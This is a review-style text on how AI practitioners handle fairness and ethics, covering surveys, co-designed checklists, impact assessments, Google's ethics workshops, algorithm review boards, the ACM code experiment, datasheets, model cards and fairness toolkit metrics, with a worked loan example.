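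Oldfield's survey is very thin evidence. It was advertised to more than 2,000 people and 21 replied, compared with 267 in the original survey. About 45% of the 21 gave fairness priority, and even in a random sample of that size the margin of error would be 21 percentage points. Half of the respondents worked for companies with fewer than 250 employees, whereas very large companies were much better represented in the original. The survey also dates from around 2021, so it cannot support a claim about what happened after 2023. Some answers were worse than in the original, with a smaller share of respondents considering fairness when they collected data. Oldfield concluded that, overall, very little had changed.

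Some practitioners declined to answer Oldfield's survey about their work because their employer might not like it, but were happy to fill in a second survey that was presented as a study of how people perceive AI and contained many of the same questions. Of the roughly 19 respondents to the second survey who worked on AI products, 84% said they considered fairness, but only 36% had a process for auditing their product. The title of a survey can evidently change who answers it, and people answer a general question about fairness much more favourably than a question about a specific procedure.

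### Has practice changed since 2023?

Deng and colleagues base their claim of progress on many more studies than these two. In research published between 2019 and 2022, many developers did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some believed that their products raised no ethical issues. Those who tested for fairness often did so only after a scandal, and many had never heard of the free software for measuring it. Studies published since 2023 report more ethics jobs, regular tests, and toolkits that practitioners have adapted to their own products. One 2024 study found that fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where their company supported it.

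Some of this contrast comes from how many papers were published in each period and whom researchers interviewed. By the review's yearly counts, 107 of the 161 papers appeared from 2023 onwards, so the later period offered about twice as many opportunities to find a company with good procedures. Researchers also tend to recruit ethics specialists, who are easy to find. Jessie Smith and others reported in 2025 that practitioners had built dedicated procedures for fairness testing, but their interviewees were fairness specialists. Their study is good evidence that such procedures exist, but it doesn't show what happens in teams without a specialist.

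Publication dates can also mislead, because papers appear long after the fieldwork. Nahar and colleagues published in 2025, but the data scientists who ignored the ethics templates did so in 2023, when practice was supposedly already improving.

Deng and colleagues also contrast the car-loan project with studies from 2024 and 2025 in which teams consider bias while still defining the problem. Passi watched his colleagues at work, but most studies in the review rely on what practitioners say. If an interviewer had asked CarCorp's staff in 2017 whether they thought about fairness at the start of a project, some might well have said yes. A fair comparison would need someone to watch a similar team today.

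Practitioners also have more reason than before to give the approved answer. Once a company has an ethics policy, a developer who says that nobody tests for bias is admitting to a breach of it. Interview questions can add to the pressure. Smith and colleagues' interview guide included a question about whether product managers thought it important for organisations to use generative AI responsibly, which few people would deny. It also included a question about whether their team took action to do so, with examples such as bias tests and audits. No study measures how much this pressure has grown, but it would push the results in the direction that the review reports.

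The growth in dedicated roles is the most reliable part of the claim, because job titles are harder to exaggerate than attitudes. Awareness has probably grown too, if only because practitioners now hear about AI ethics so often. The claim about routine testing is weaker. In the poll of business leaders, the share actively working to reduce unfairness fell between 2024 and 2025, and most teams in the large Microsoft study had no proper way to evaluate their products. Regular fairness tests may have spread among specialists and large companies while many newer teams do without them.

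### Why so few researchers watch teams at work

Passi and Jackson say research inside companies is scarce because of restricted access, confidentiality and non-disclosure. A company that admits an observer risks exposing trade secrets and embarrassing decisions, and gets little in return. Passi offered his labour as a data scientist, which probably helped, but few researchers have the skills or can spare six months. An interviewer could talk to dozens of people at many companies in that time.

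Confidentiality also limits what researchers can publish. Do-Ngoc and Carmel blurred their interviewees' employers, job titles, technologies and locations because the field is so small that readers might recognise someone. Such precautions protect people who speak frankly but prevent other researchers from returning to the same company to see whether anything has changed. They can also make one company look like two, as they did with DataVector and DeepNetwork.

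A study of one company can disprove a general claim, though it cannot show how common a problem is. The organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed is enough to show that good materials do not guarantee engagement, and companies that care less seem unlikely to do better. DataVector applied data science to ordinary business problems and did little research of its own, so it is a poor guide to Google or OpenAI, but the way its teams chose their targets may be typical of many companies that researchers seldom visit.

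The largest gap concerns generative AI. Deng and colleagues consider it unclear whether older findings about documentation and accountability still hold there, and they call for researchers to spend long periods inside companies, perhaps as team members. Nahar and colleagues' fieldwork, among the most recent, ended in November 2023.

Observation may matter even more for teams that build on language models. CarCorp's staff had to choose an explicit target because their model could not work without one. A team using a language model can skip this step, and may define a good answer only through its instructions to the model and colleagues' reactions to a few sample replies. If someone rewrites an instruction so that a medical chatbot sends fewer people to a doctor, the change could affect patients as much as the 500 cut-off would have affected borrowers, but the team might remember it only as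 an improvement in tone.

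## Checklists, impact assessments, workshops and review boards designed with practitioners

A fixed procedure might catch a change like this, because it gives a team a set time to question its choices and a place to record the answers. Researchers have developed several such procedures through co-design with the practitioners who will use them, hoping that staff won't ignore procedures that fit their work. The procedures address different barriers. A checklist turns a vague principle into tasks, and an impact assessment records whom a product might harm and who is responsible for it. A workshop is meant to change what engineers regard as their job, and a review board can refuse a launch in some organisations.

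### A fairness checklist

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) describe developing a checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They wanted to avoid a mistake other industries had made. After several airline crashes in the 1980s, researchers found that aircraft manufacturers had often written the pre-flight checklists, that airlines seldom adapted them, and that pilots skipped or merged items that seemed redundant. Surgeons at first refused to use checklists.

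Pilots use checklists to remember agreed steps, but there are no agreed steps for making a hiring tool fair. Madaio and colleagues therefore modeled their fairness checklist on structural engineering, where engineers use checklists to make sure that the right people have met and discussed the risks.

The researchers began with 14 interviews, while two of them and some colleagues wrote a first draft of the checklist. They then held 27 workshops in which participants stuck notes on items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or hard. In the second round, participants also reacted to storyboards that showed teams using the checklist well or badly.

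The checklist follows six stages of a project: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. At the first stage, the team writes down what the product is for, who will use it and whom else it will affect, then looks for ways it could harm each group. At the second, it defines its data and its own criteria for fairness. Later it tests the product with a range of people, compares the results by group, and keeps checking after launch that the product still meets the criteria. The practitioners wanted to do all this at points where they already paused their work, and they helped identify those points. The team's own members are the main readers of the answers, though at several stages they also seek comments from outside experts and groups the product may affect.

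If the team finds a harm in the prototype, it should revise the system. If it can't, it should document why, plan for the consequences and consider abandoning development. The final stage has a similar item, with withdrawal or shutdown as the last resort. The word "consider" leaves the decision to the team. There is no pass mark. Some practitioners had worried that a numerical target would be easy to game.

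Participants found the checklist items on consulting affected groups and monitoring fairness after launch particularly difficult. Most thought they lacked the resources or methods for consultation, and several said their teams tracked revenue, speed and use after launch but not fairness. The researchers kept these items. Some practitioners had trouble with the whole format, because start-ups often had no formal development process to attach a checklist to and consultants could no longer follow a system after handing it to a client.

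### Fitting the checklist to a team

The checklist came with an instruction to adapt it. For *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 practitioners from seven organisations to study how much work this involves. Because only three had used the checklist, much of the study concerns how people would adapt it rather than how they had done so.

One participant, who had used a different ethics checklist on health projects, described going through it at a half-day kick-off meeting and adding rules on patient privacy. Participants mostly expected data scientists to advise on which parts applied and a product or project manager to lead the work, since these managers already dealt with compliance. One wanted to add the questions to existing reviews because colleagues had "review fatigue". Ethics specialists had described this kind of "piggybacking" in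 earlier interviews. It risks leading a team to treat fairness as part of privacy.

Someone still has to turn each checklist item into a task with a deadline. One participant loved a prompt to consider who would gain or lose power because of the system, but expected colleagues to reply, "Well, what do I do about that?" The checklist brought the guidance closer to the product, but the guidance was still vague.

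The discussion a checklist prompts may be more useful than the finished list. One participant's team on a health project had discussed at the start when a model should include race or gender. When the question came up again, colleagues could refer back to that discussion and recall that they needed the data to measure how effects differed between groups. Another participant thought the main result of a checklist that people really follow is awareness, which stays with them on later projects.

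Hardly any participants knew who should judge whether a team had completed a checklist item properly, or who could halt a project if the answers were bad. One product manager wanted a trained adviser on the team with authority to approve the work. Without such a person, a checklist could reproduce the situation product managers described in interviews, where everyone assumes somebody else has checked.

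### Ethical user stories

A team can also write an ethical concern into its list of planned work. Many software teams describe features as user stories, short sentences that state who wants what, and why. Erika Halme and other researchers in Finland have proposed writing ethical requirements in the same form. For a hiring tool, one might read: "As a rejected applicant, I want to know the main reason for the decision, so that I can challenge a mistake."

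The team writes the user story while planning, and the product manager sees it beside every other feature. Engineers estimate the work, and testers can later check whether the product does what the story describes. If it doesn't, the story stays unfinished and visible. This should help practitioners who can't turn a worry about a product into something a team could schedule. However, the story competes with every other feature for the team's time, and a manager with a launch date can keep moving it to the next release. The format works much better for adding a missing explanation or safeguard than for objecting that nobody should build the tool.

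### An impact assessment template

An impact assessment covers the whole product in one document, including its uses, possible harms and safeguards. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, cite a count of 38 methods by 2021, which varied widely in topic and format. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. The requirement applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that assess credit or price life and health insurance. These organisations will need much of the information from the company that built the system.

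The researchers, all from Nokia Bell Labs, started from the Act and two voluntary frameworks, the American NIST framework and the ISO 42001 standard. They drafted a template with two compliance experts, then revised it in sessions with 14 practitioners and six more experts. The result has five sections:

| Section | What the team records |
|---|---|
| Use and teams | The product's purpose, technical capability, field of use, users and subjects, then its components, data, test results and the people who oversee it |
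| Risks | Each risk, with its likelihood and seriousness |
| Mitigation | Safeguards for each group of risks |
| Benefits | Expected gains for users, organisations and society |
| Governance | Who is responsible and how to report a problem |

The distinction between users and subjects matters for a hiring tool because the recruiter uses the tool, while the applicant bears the consequences. Practitioners had struggled to imagine realistic risks for each type of person and organisation mentioned in the regulations. The template therefore groups risks by whether they come from the technology, from people's interaction with it, or from its wider effects on society. A team fills in the template by responding to 32 short statements.

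Companies usually assess impact shortly before release, for compliance staff to read. Participants also wanted to use the impact assessment template during design and whenever circumstances changed. One expert cited a national system for estimating people's job prospects that became unusable during the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams record a safeguard for each risk they find, but the template has no rule for a serious risk without an adequate safeguard, so someone has to decide what to do without guidance from the template.

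The test of the template was weak. A researcher and a designer responded to the 32 statements for a meeting-assistance app they had helped build, and two of the template's creators arranged the answers into a report. Eight practitioners and five compliance experts then read this report alongside a simpler one in a conventional format. They rated the new report as more complete and broader in scope, but rated its fit with the EU AI Act lower than its fit with the other two frameworks. They also rated the template as easy to complete, though they only had to read it in the test.

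Bogucka and colleagues describe the eight practitioners as new to the project, but the practitioners' published ages, specialities and years of experience are almost identical to those of eight people who had helped design the template. Two of the five experts also closely match earlier participants. These matches may be a mistake in the published table. If they aren't, many of the people who rated the template had also helped design it.

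Six respondents wanted software to fill in the report, and the researchers have proposed a system in which a language model suggests risks and safeguards for experts to check. Such tools would save time, which many teams lack, but could also remove much of the discussion that seemed to be the most useful part of adapting a checklist.

### Google's moral imagination workshops

Forms do little for engineers who think that harm is somebody else's responsibility. Google's moral imagination workshops aim to get engineers to see the ethical side of a product as part of their own work. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 70 of these workshops, held between 2019 and 2025 with about 1,000 people in product and research teams. It defines moral imagination as the ability to notice that one's view of a situation is limited and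 to imagine other views and options.

A team lead, product manager or other team member asks for a workshop. A facilitator meets that person beforehand to learn about the project, agree on goals and make sure the team really wants to take part. The facilitators then prepare a "technomoral scenario", a story set in a future where the ethical consequences of the team's technology have become visible. The workshop takes one or two days and has three phases:

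1. **Reflect.** Participants play people with a stake in the technology, such as users, regulators, members of an affected community or someone who wants to misuse it. They describe how it looks from that position.
2. **Articulate.** The team discusses which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what responsibilities the team has and what it is unsure about. Facilitators introduce ideas such as autonomy or dignity when engineers struggle to express an intuition.
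3. **Action.** The team writes "Responsibility Objectives", which commit it to particular investigations, design changes or reviews, and adds them to its normal planning documents.

Afterwards, the facilitators discuss what worked and, where possible, check whether the team carried out its objectives. Nobody passes or fails the team. If the team discovers a serious problem, it can change its plans, and facilitators encourage it to ask whether it should pursue the project at all. None of the five episodes that Lange and colleagues recount in detail ends with a team dropping a product.

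### When engineers take a workshop seriously

Lange and colleagues explain why workshops succeed or fail in terms of "epistemic trust", the degree to which practitioners find a workshop, its facilitators and its content credible, relevant and usable. They identify five conditions for this trust and 23 "failure modes", typical ways in which a workshop loses it.

**Relevance** means that participants can connect the discussion to their own product. They lose that connection when talk of fairness stays general, when the scenario is too far in the future, or when people drift into discussing their personal values. Facilitators consistently considered a well-tailored scenario the most important factor in success.

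**Inclusivity** means that junior staff and people outside engineering can speak and disagree. In one workshop, a senior manager used ethical considerations to justify decisions he had already made, and posted his thoughts in the shared chat during time set aside for individual reflection. The facilitators began collecting written answers before discussion and inviting junior members by name to speak. By the afternoon, junior engineers were challenging the manager's account. Teams that got on well sometimes agreed too quickly.

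**Agency** means that participants do the ethical thinking themselves. Long introductions to the history of philosophy made them passive listeners. Other participants joined in but passed responsibility on, with phrases such as "that's a policy decision".

**Authority** concerns the facilitators' credibility. When one facilitator got the architecture of a complex networked system wrong, team members exchanged glances and withdrew. A colleague with more technical knowledge admitted the error and showed that the ethical point still held, and the team then found risks specific to its system. Not every workshop recovered from such a mistake. Philosophical jargon such as "deontology" also put engineers off.

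**Alignment** means that participants see ethics as helping their work. Those who had been through a disappointing ethics review or compulsory training often came to the workshop expecting an obstacle. Teams close to a deadline sometimes postponed the workshop just when they most needed it. Workshops tended to influence later discussions when their objectives went into planning documents, and typically had little effect when they ended in general conversation.

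Four of the 23 failures come from conflicts between these conditions. A facilitator with a strong technical background may gain authority but accept the engineers' view of a problem too readily. Calling on quiet participants helped in the workshop with the senior manager, but elsewhere it produced reluctant, minimal answers. The most serious conflict concerns alignment, because presenting ethics as good for the product makes engineers more receptive but may leave them less able to argue that the product is a bad idea.

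Lange and colleagues derive nine design principles from these failures:

| Principle | What facilitators do | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual tailoring | Build the scenario around the team's actual technology | Abstract or irrelevant discussion |
| Non-adversarial framing | Present the workshop as a joint exploration | A feeling of being judged |
| Dual-expertise facilitation | Combine technical and ethical knowledge, if necessary in a pair | Technical mistakes and jargon |
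| Structured voice distribution | Spread speaking time and invite dissent | Domination by senior staff and hasty agreement |
| Deliberative ownership | Ask questions and leave the answers to the team | Passivity and passing on responsibility |
| Benevolent challenge | Question assumptions while acknowledging the team's constraints | Defensiveness, or an impression of naivety |
| Goal transparency | Agree on goals in advance and discuss any differences | Conflicting expectations |
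| Artefact integration | Put commitments into existing planning documents | Insights that nobody acts on |
| Scenario method framing | Explain the purpose of the role-play | Embarrassment or ridicule |

The principles are sensible, but nobody has tested whether they prevent the failures listed beside them. Lange and colleagues, most of them Google employees, developed and ran the programme, and they call their findings "practitioner hypotheses". Lange, who lists no Google post, observed ten workshops and interviewed facilitators and some participants, which partly checks the facilitators' own notes. The researchers did not formally measure outcomes or follow up with teams systematically. Teams that wrote objectives into their plans may already have been more committed.

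All the teams volunteered, though not every member chose to attend, so even the failures involved fairly willing participants. Lange and colleagues warn that compulsory sessions could make people defensive. Yet a developer in Nahar and colleagues' study would use an ethics template only if the organisation required it. Requiring people to take part can probably get a template filled in, but it seems less likely to produce a frank discussion.

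The researchers claim that trust within a team is necessary for responsible innovation, not that it is sufficient. Even this may be too strong, since a company can require engineers to fix a fault whether or not they trust the person who found it.

### Algorithm review boards

A review board is a committee inside an organisation that examines algorithms during development or before release. It addresses the question that a checklist or template leaves open, of who decides when a team's answers are worrying. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 technical staff in the summer of 2023 from companies, government, universities and non-profit organisations. Eight described a board at their organisation:

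| Sector | What the board reviews | How members join | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Algorithms selected by risk | Volunteer | The board only advises |
| Technology | Documentation | Volunteer | The board only advises |
| Health | Everything | Volunteer | Majority vote |
| Health | Documentation | Volunteer | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | Part of their job | The co-chairs |
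| Health | Whatever developers submit | Volunteer | The board only advises |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, more closely where risk is higher | Part of their job | Consensus |

Developers typically send documents or a technical report to the review board, whose members often read them separately instead of meeting. Members may include lawyers, privacy officers, statisticians, clinicians or data scientists. Some boards score the algorithm against set requirements, and some examine it at several points in development so they can ask for changes or approve it on conditions. In one finance organisation, approval took from a moment for a low-risk model to a month for a complex one. In one health organisation, approval could take more than a year if a tool worked with electronic health records.

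Five of the eight boards had the power to decide, so the common complaint that such bodies lack authority is only partly true here. The three without it included the only board at a technology company. All three boards whose members served as part of their job could refuse an algorithm, compared with two of the five that relied on volunteers. Eight boards are too few to establish a pattern, but an organisation that gives staff working time for reviews may also be more willing to give them a veto. Banks also had an advantage because they already reviewed financial models in this way. Ten of the 17 interviewees said that fitting in with existing procedures was important for success, more than mentioned any other factor.

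Thirteen interviewees described tension between ethics work and profit, and seven of them said colleagues thought governance cost money because it slowed development. Four organisations had one person approve algorithms. This made decisions quick and responsibility clear, but interviewees worried about that person's workload, limited knowledge and conflicts of interest.

Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards appeared to be the most used and most effective of the approaches they heard about. The claim about use is doubtful, because 13 organisations had a written policy and only eight had a board. The claim about effectiveness rests on opinion, since nearly all the interviewees found it hard to define success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one counted problems caught before release. One finance interviewee pointed to the absence of public failures, which could reflect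 good reviews, good luck or a lack of outside scrutiny. Another effect of this difficulty may be on jobs, as one interviewee said ethics staff were often among the first to be dismissed because ordinary performance measures did not show the harm they had prevented.

### Box-ticking and permission to speak

The main criticism of these procedures is that people without enough time or authority will complete them and change nothing. Some practitioners who helped to design the 2020 checklist feared this. One recalled that colleagues had ticked off a security checklist and wrongly assumed that their product was secure. Another said that product managers had an incentive to look as if they had done the right thing. The team in Nahar and colleagues' study that filled in its ethics templates only for its clients' benefit supports the criticism. Deng and colleagues urge regulators to put real accountability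 ahead of procedural compliance. The Google researchers acknowledge a subtler risk, that a team will reduce a large ethical commitment to a small task that fits its existing plans.

An empty procedure can be worse than none, because the completed form gives the company something to show its critics.

Defenders reply that a formal step gives staff a legitimate occasion to speak, since raising fairness is part of the job if it is on the checklist. One participant in a 2020 study by Madaio and colleagues complained, "There's no checkpoint where someone's supposed to say something", so anyone who raised a concern became an "annoying squeaky wheel". Another said that a team short of time first drops whatever isn't part of an official process, however much its members care.

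Other kinds of checklist provide some evidence for this reply. A participant recalled that when the company introduced checks on whether disabled people could use its products, one person's request for a review was enough. At first, teams still launched products with accessibility faults, but later they delayed launches to fix them. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, nurses felt more able to raise safety concerns and surgeons were more likely to listen. These examples suggest that a procedure can begin as paperwork and become effective. But participants thought a fairness checklist would take hold only if senior leaders made fairness a priority, as they had with accessibility, so the checklist may not be the main reason for the improvement.

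The reply is convincing about concerns that people keep to themselves because raising them is awkward, but much less so about concerns that managers hear and reject. A checklist might have recorded the engineer's objection to the flood insurance feature, but it would not have given him the power to change the feature. A company could find out which situation it is in by counting how often a completed checklist or review leads to a change, a delay or a cancellation, though none of these studies reports such a count.

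### What co-design can establish

Co-design is a good way to find out whether a procedure fits people's work. Practitioners told researchers to arrange the checklist by project stage and to group the template's risks into categories that practitioners could understand. Researchers working alone might have got both wrong. Co-design can also show that people are willing to use a procedure, though it is much easier to express willingness in a workshop than to follow the procedure before a launch.

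These studies cannot show that an ethics procedure reduces harm, because none of them compared the products of teams that used one with those of teams that did not. By contrast, researchers tested the surgical checklist by comparing deaths and complications before and after hospitals adopted it. The researchers who developed the fairness checklist planned trials with teams in 2020, but their study four years later was about adapting it. A trial would be difficult because many harms are hard to count and appear long after launch, but it would be possible. For example, a company could give the checklist to a random half of its hiring-tool teams and compare how well the finished tools treat qualified women.

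Fitting these tools into existing work can also be the wrong goal, since existing work produced the harm. The participants were practitioners and compliance experts, seldom the applicants or patients whom a product might hurt, and they preferred items that fit easily into their routines. If the checklist's developers had dropped every item that practitioners found difficult, they would have lost consultation with affected groups and monitoring after launch, probably the two best ways to discover a harm that nobody on the team had imagined.

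## Experiments and user tests of ethics codes, documentation and tools

Researchers have made such comparisons for remedies that are easier to test, including codes of ethics, standard documents for data and models, and software that suggests possible harms. Most of the experiments are small and take place outside participants' real work.

### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics since 1972, which it describes as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. The professionals had at least five years' experience. All participants imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The researchers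 told a random half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

Participants then read 11 short dilemmas about software in general, not AI, mostly based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one dilemma, a developer could copy company code to a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Among professionals, 84% of each group would have stayed late (41 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics and 47 of the 56 who had not). There was no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma, for students or for professionals.

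A null result like this rules out a very large effect, but not a smaller one that would still be useful. Another dilemma, modelled on Volkswagen's emissions scandal, was whether to write software to evade a test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals with the code were willing (43%), and 21 of the 56 without it (38%). The margin of error for a difference between two groups is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), which here comes to about 19 percentage points. The code could therefore have lowered the share of willing developers by as much as 13 points or raised it by as much as 24. On a question that divides people evenly, an experiment of this size would have a good chance of detecting the code's effect only if the code changed at least about 27 answers in every 100.

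The design also made an effect hard to find. Participants in the comparison group had just read that their employer had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder about ethics. McNamara and colleagues also preferred dilemmas on which people in a pilot study had disagreed. This was sensible because easy choices don't require a code, but broad principles may offer little guidance on close ones. Most of the students in the code group at least opened the background page or the code, but the researchers did not track the professionals' reading.

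A code can also give an employee who already thinks a request is wrong a reason to cite when refusing it. McNamara and colleagues mention this benefit in their review of earlier research, but their dilemmas could not test it because participants had no manager to refuse. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) makes a related criticism of codes, arguing that questions such as whether to build a product at all belong to business ethics and are not for developers to settle. It recommends that developers deliberate about the ethical questions they can influence.

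McNamara and colleagues also asked whether familiarity with a real scandal changes decisions, with more encouraging results. After the questionnaire, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them had been willing to write the test-evading software. Judging by the counts, 12 of the other 44 had been willing. The researchers suggest that developers might decide better if they saw how their choices resemble cases in the news. This is plausible, but the study didn't assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

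### Ethics training and later behaviour

Teaching looks more effective in surveys of engineers. In *Learning to prioritize the public good*, Cech and Finelli (2024) asked a representative sample of practising US engineers whether and where they had learned about their duty to protect the public. Those who had learned about it in engineering classes understood their responsibilities better, and were more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work and to have acted on an issue that concerned them. Training in other parts of college, at work or through professional societies had comparatively little impact, and nearly a third of the engineers had never had any training on this duty.

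This does not contradict the ACM experiment, since a course takes much longer than reading a code and the survey asked about years of work. But the engineers were not randomly assigned to classes, so the difference between trained and untrained engineers could exist even if the classes had no effect. Suppose half of all engineers care a good deal about public welfare, and 60% of them act on problems, compared with 20% of the rest. If 80% of those who care took an ethics class and 40% of the others did, 47% of the trained engineers would have acted on a problem, compared with 30% of the untrained.

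Other explanations are possible. Engineers who have faced a serious problem may be more likely to remember a lecture about it. Some branches of engineering may both teach more ethics and have more obvious dangers, such as a bridge collapsing. Noticing more problems also gives an engineer more chances to act on one, so the two results are not independent.

The weak results for workplace training can support either side. If conscientious engineers just remembered all their training better, workplace training should also have been linked to action, so the weak results count in favour of the classes. But because companies often make training compulsory, the people who receive it may be less unusual than those who choose an ethics class, and the link might disappear for that reason.

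*Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineers' Responses* (Cech, Finelli and colleagues, 2022) presented each of 120 employed engineers with one of four dilemmas, chosen at random. Engineers who recalled undergraduate training in public welfare responsibility were less likely to call the dilemma irrelevant to their work, to feel uncomfortable about reporting it, or to expect colleagues to respect them less if they did. The training itself was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused these differences.

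Engineering education as a whole may reduce students' concern for the public. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (Cech, 2014) followed students at four American colleges and argued that their interest in public welfare may decline during their studies. If so, an ethics class could help by slowing the decline. A better test of ethics classes would compare the last students to graduate before a university made such a class compulsory with the first to graduate afterwards, since neither group would have chosen whether to take it. None of these studies is specifically about AI developers.

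### Datasheets and the people who read them

Documentation is meant to help people decide whether to use a dataset or model that others made. Timnit Gebru and others proposed datasheets that record why a dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected it and what uses they recommend. For instance, a developer who downloads a set of medical images could learn from the datasheet that nearly all the patients came from one hospital.

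In a test of datasheets published in 2021, Karen Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a machine learning task. The 11 who also had a datasheet referred to it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12. Participants without a datasheet also recognised problems, so the datasheet seems to have sped up and deepened a process that many engineers could begin unaided. Mentioning a problem does not mean an engineer would refuse to use the data, and people talking to a researcher may voice doubts they would normally ignore.

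Boyd's participants received a finished datasheet. In a company, somebody has to write it, and that person often knows the data too well to see what a stranger would need to know. Deng and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Amy Heger and others, in which practitioners documented their data piecemeal and with little connection to goals such as fairness. The team that writes the documentation also has little incentive to do so, because the benefit goes mostly to another team.

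### Model cards in practice

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and others proposed the model card, a similar document for models. It has nine sections, including intended uses, training data, ethical considerations and results broken down by group. Many companies adopted the term. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, displays each model's description under the heading "Model Card".

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, checked how far developers followed the proposal. They collected 132 model documents, of which 30 made no mention of model cards and served as a comparison, and asked 22 yes-or-no questions about each:

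| Topic | Share of documents that covered it |
|---|---|
| Situations in which people should not use the model | 32% |
| Any discussion of bias or ethics | 35% |
| How the developers tried to reduce ethical problems | under 10% |
| Measurements to support claims about ethics | under 10% |

These figures are generous because even a vague sentence counted as a yes. One company wrote on its card that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving out demographic data, but it did not discuss other possible sources. Other facts can still reveal a person's sex, as the case of hiring tools shows.

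Of the 50 Hugging Face cards, only one discussed ethics or bias. On average, these cards contained about as much information as the documents that did not mention model cards. Although Hugging Face had provided instructions and training material, calling a page a model card evidently did little to make people fill it in. Cards were more complete when they came from companies or from developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who had adopted the format voluntarily, though those developers may have cared more to begin with.

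*Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024) examined 265 documents that discussed ethics. The documents mostly described risks and restricted certain uses. Advice on reducing the risks was scarce and seldom specific enough to follow, and many projects had copied their ethics passages word for word from elsewhere. A company that builds on such a model learns that the model may be biased, but not which groups to test or what to do about a bad result.

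### A tool that prompts for missing sections

Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, an extension for the notebook software in which data scientists write and run code. A panel beside the code lists the sections of a model card. Moving the cursor over a heading shows what belongs in that section, and the panel also links to good examples. Users can connect each section to the code it describes, and the software warns them about empty sections before they export the card.

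The researchers tested DocML on 16 people who had built and shared models. All had used notebooks in academic work, but only five had used them professionally. Eight, chosen at random, had DocML. Everyone received a notebook and an incomplete model card with three factual errors. Participants first chose between two models and completed the documentation, then built a new model with different features and updated the card. Each task lasted about 20 minutes.

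Three of the eight people with DocML added information about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. One described the likely effect on two groups of people, and two recorded that the model used race and ethnicity. The people without DocML wrote more about the model's performance. The difference in ethics information is promising, but if three of the 16 people would have written about ethics with or without DocML, there is a 10% chance that all three would be in the DocML group (C(8,3)/C(16,3)).

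DocML did not help people correct the card. Its users fixed nine of the 24 errors in their copies, and participants without it fixed ten. Better forms may not produce better information, since people can respond to a prompt without knowing whether what they write is true.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study reminders, because they had just told both groups about model cards. The difference between the groups might be larger in ordinary work, where few people would have model cards in mind. It might also disappear once users had seen the same prompt repeatedly and learned to dismiss it.

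### How fairness toolkits work

The user of a fairness toolkit supplies a model's predictions, the correct answers and each person's group, and the software calculates one or more measures of the model's fairness. IBM's AI Fairness 360 offers more than 70 such measures, according to *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025).

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. In group A, 50 are qualified. The model approves 50 people, 40 of them qualified. In group B, 20 are qualified, and the model approves 20 people, 16 of them qualified. A toolkit could report the following:

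| Measure | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | Share of all applicants approved | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants approved | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | Share of unqualified applicants approved | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

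Equal opportunity compares TP/(TP + FN) between groups, where TP is the number of qualified people approved and FN is the number of qualified people rejected. The model's rates are equal for the two groups. Yet the ratio of their overall approval rates is 20/50, or 0.4, far below the 0.8 that American employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. The false positive rate, which is the share of unqualified applicants who get a loan, is also four times as high in group A as in group B.

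The toolkit has calculated every figure correctly, but it cannot determine which one matters. That depends largely on whether the company trusts its definition of "qualified". If the definition reliably identifies people who can repay, approving more unqualified people in group B could leave them in debt. If it comes from records in which past lenders treated group B unfairly, meeting the equal opportunity criterion only means that the model applies a biased standard evenly. The company would have to look outside the software to investigate where its records came from.

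Many toolkits can also change the results, and Mim describes three ways to do this. Before training, the software can adjust the data, for instance by shifting group B's recorded figures closer to group A's while keeping everyone's rank within their group. During training, it can add a penalty for unfairness, which reduces the gap but makes the model somewhat less accurate. After training, it can move the cut-off for approval without changing the model.

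For the loan model, the third method could raise the ratio of approval rates to 0.8 by approving 40 people in group B. Only four more qualified applicants are available in that group, so at least 16 of the 20 additional loans would go to people classed as unqualified. If the company also wanted to keep equal opportunity at 80%, all 20 would have to go to such people. Approving fewer people in group A would also raise the ratio, but qualified applicants in that group would be turned down. A tool with a single button for reducing bias hides these choices from the user.

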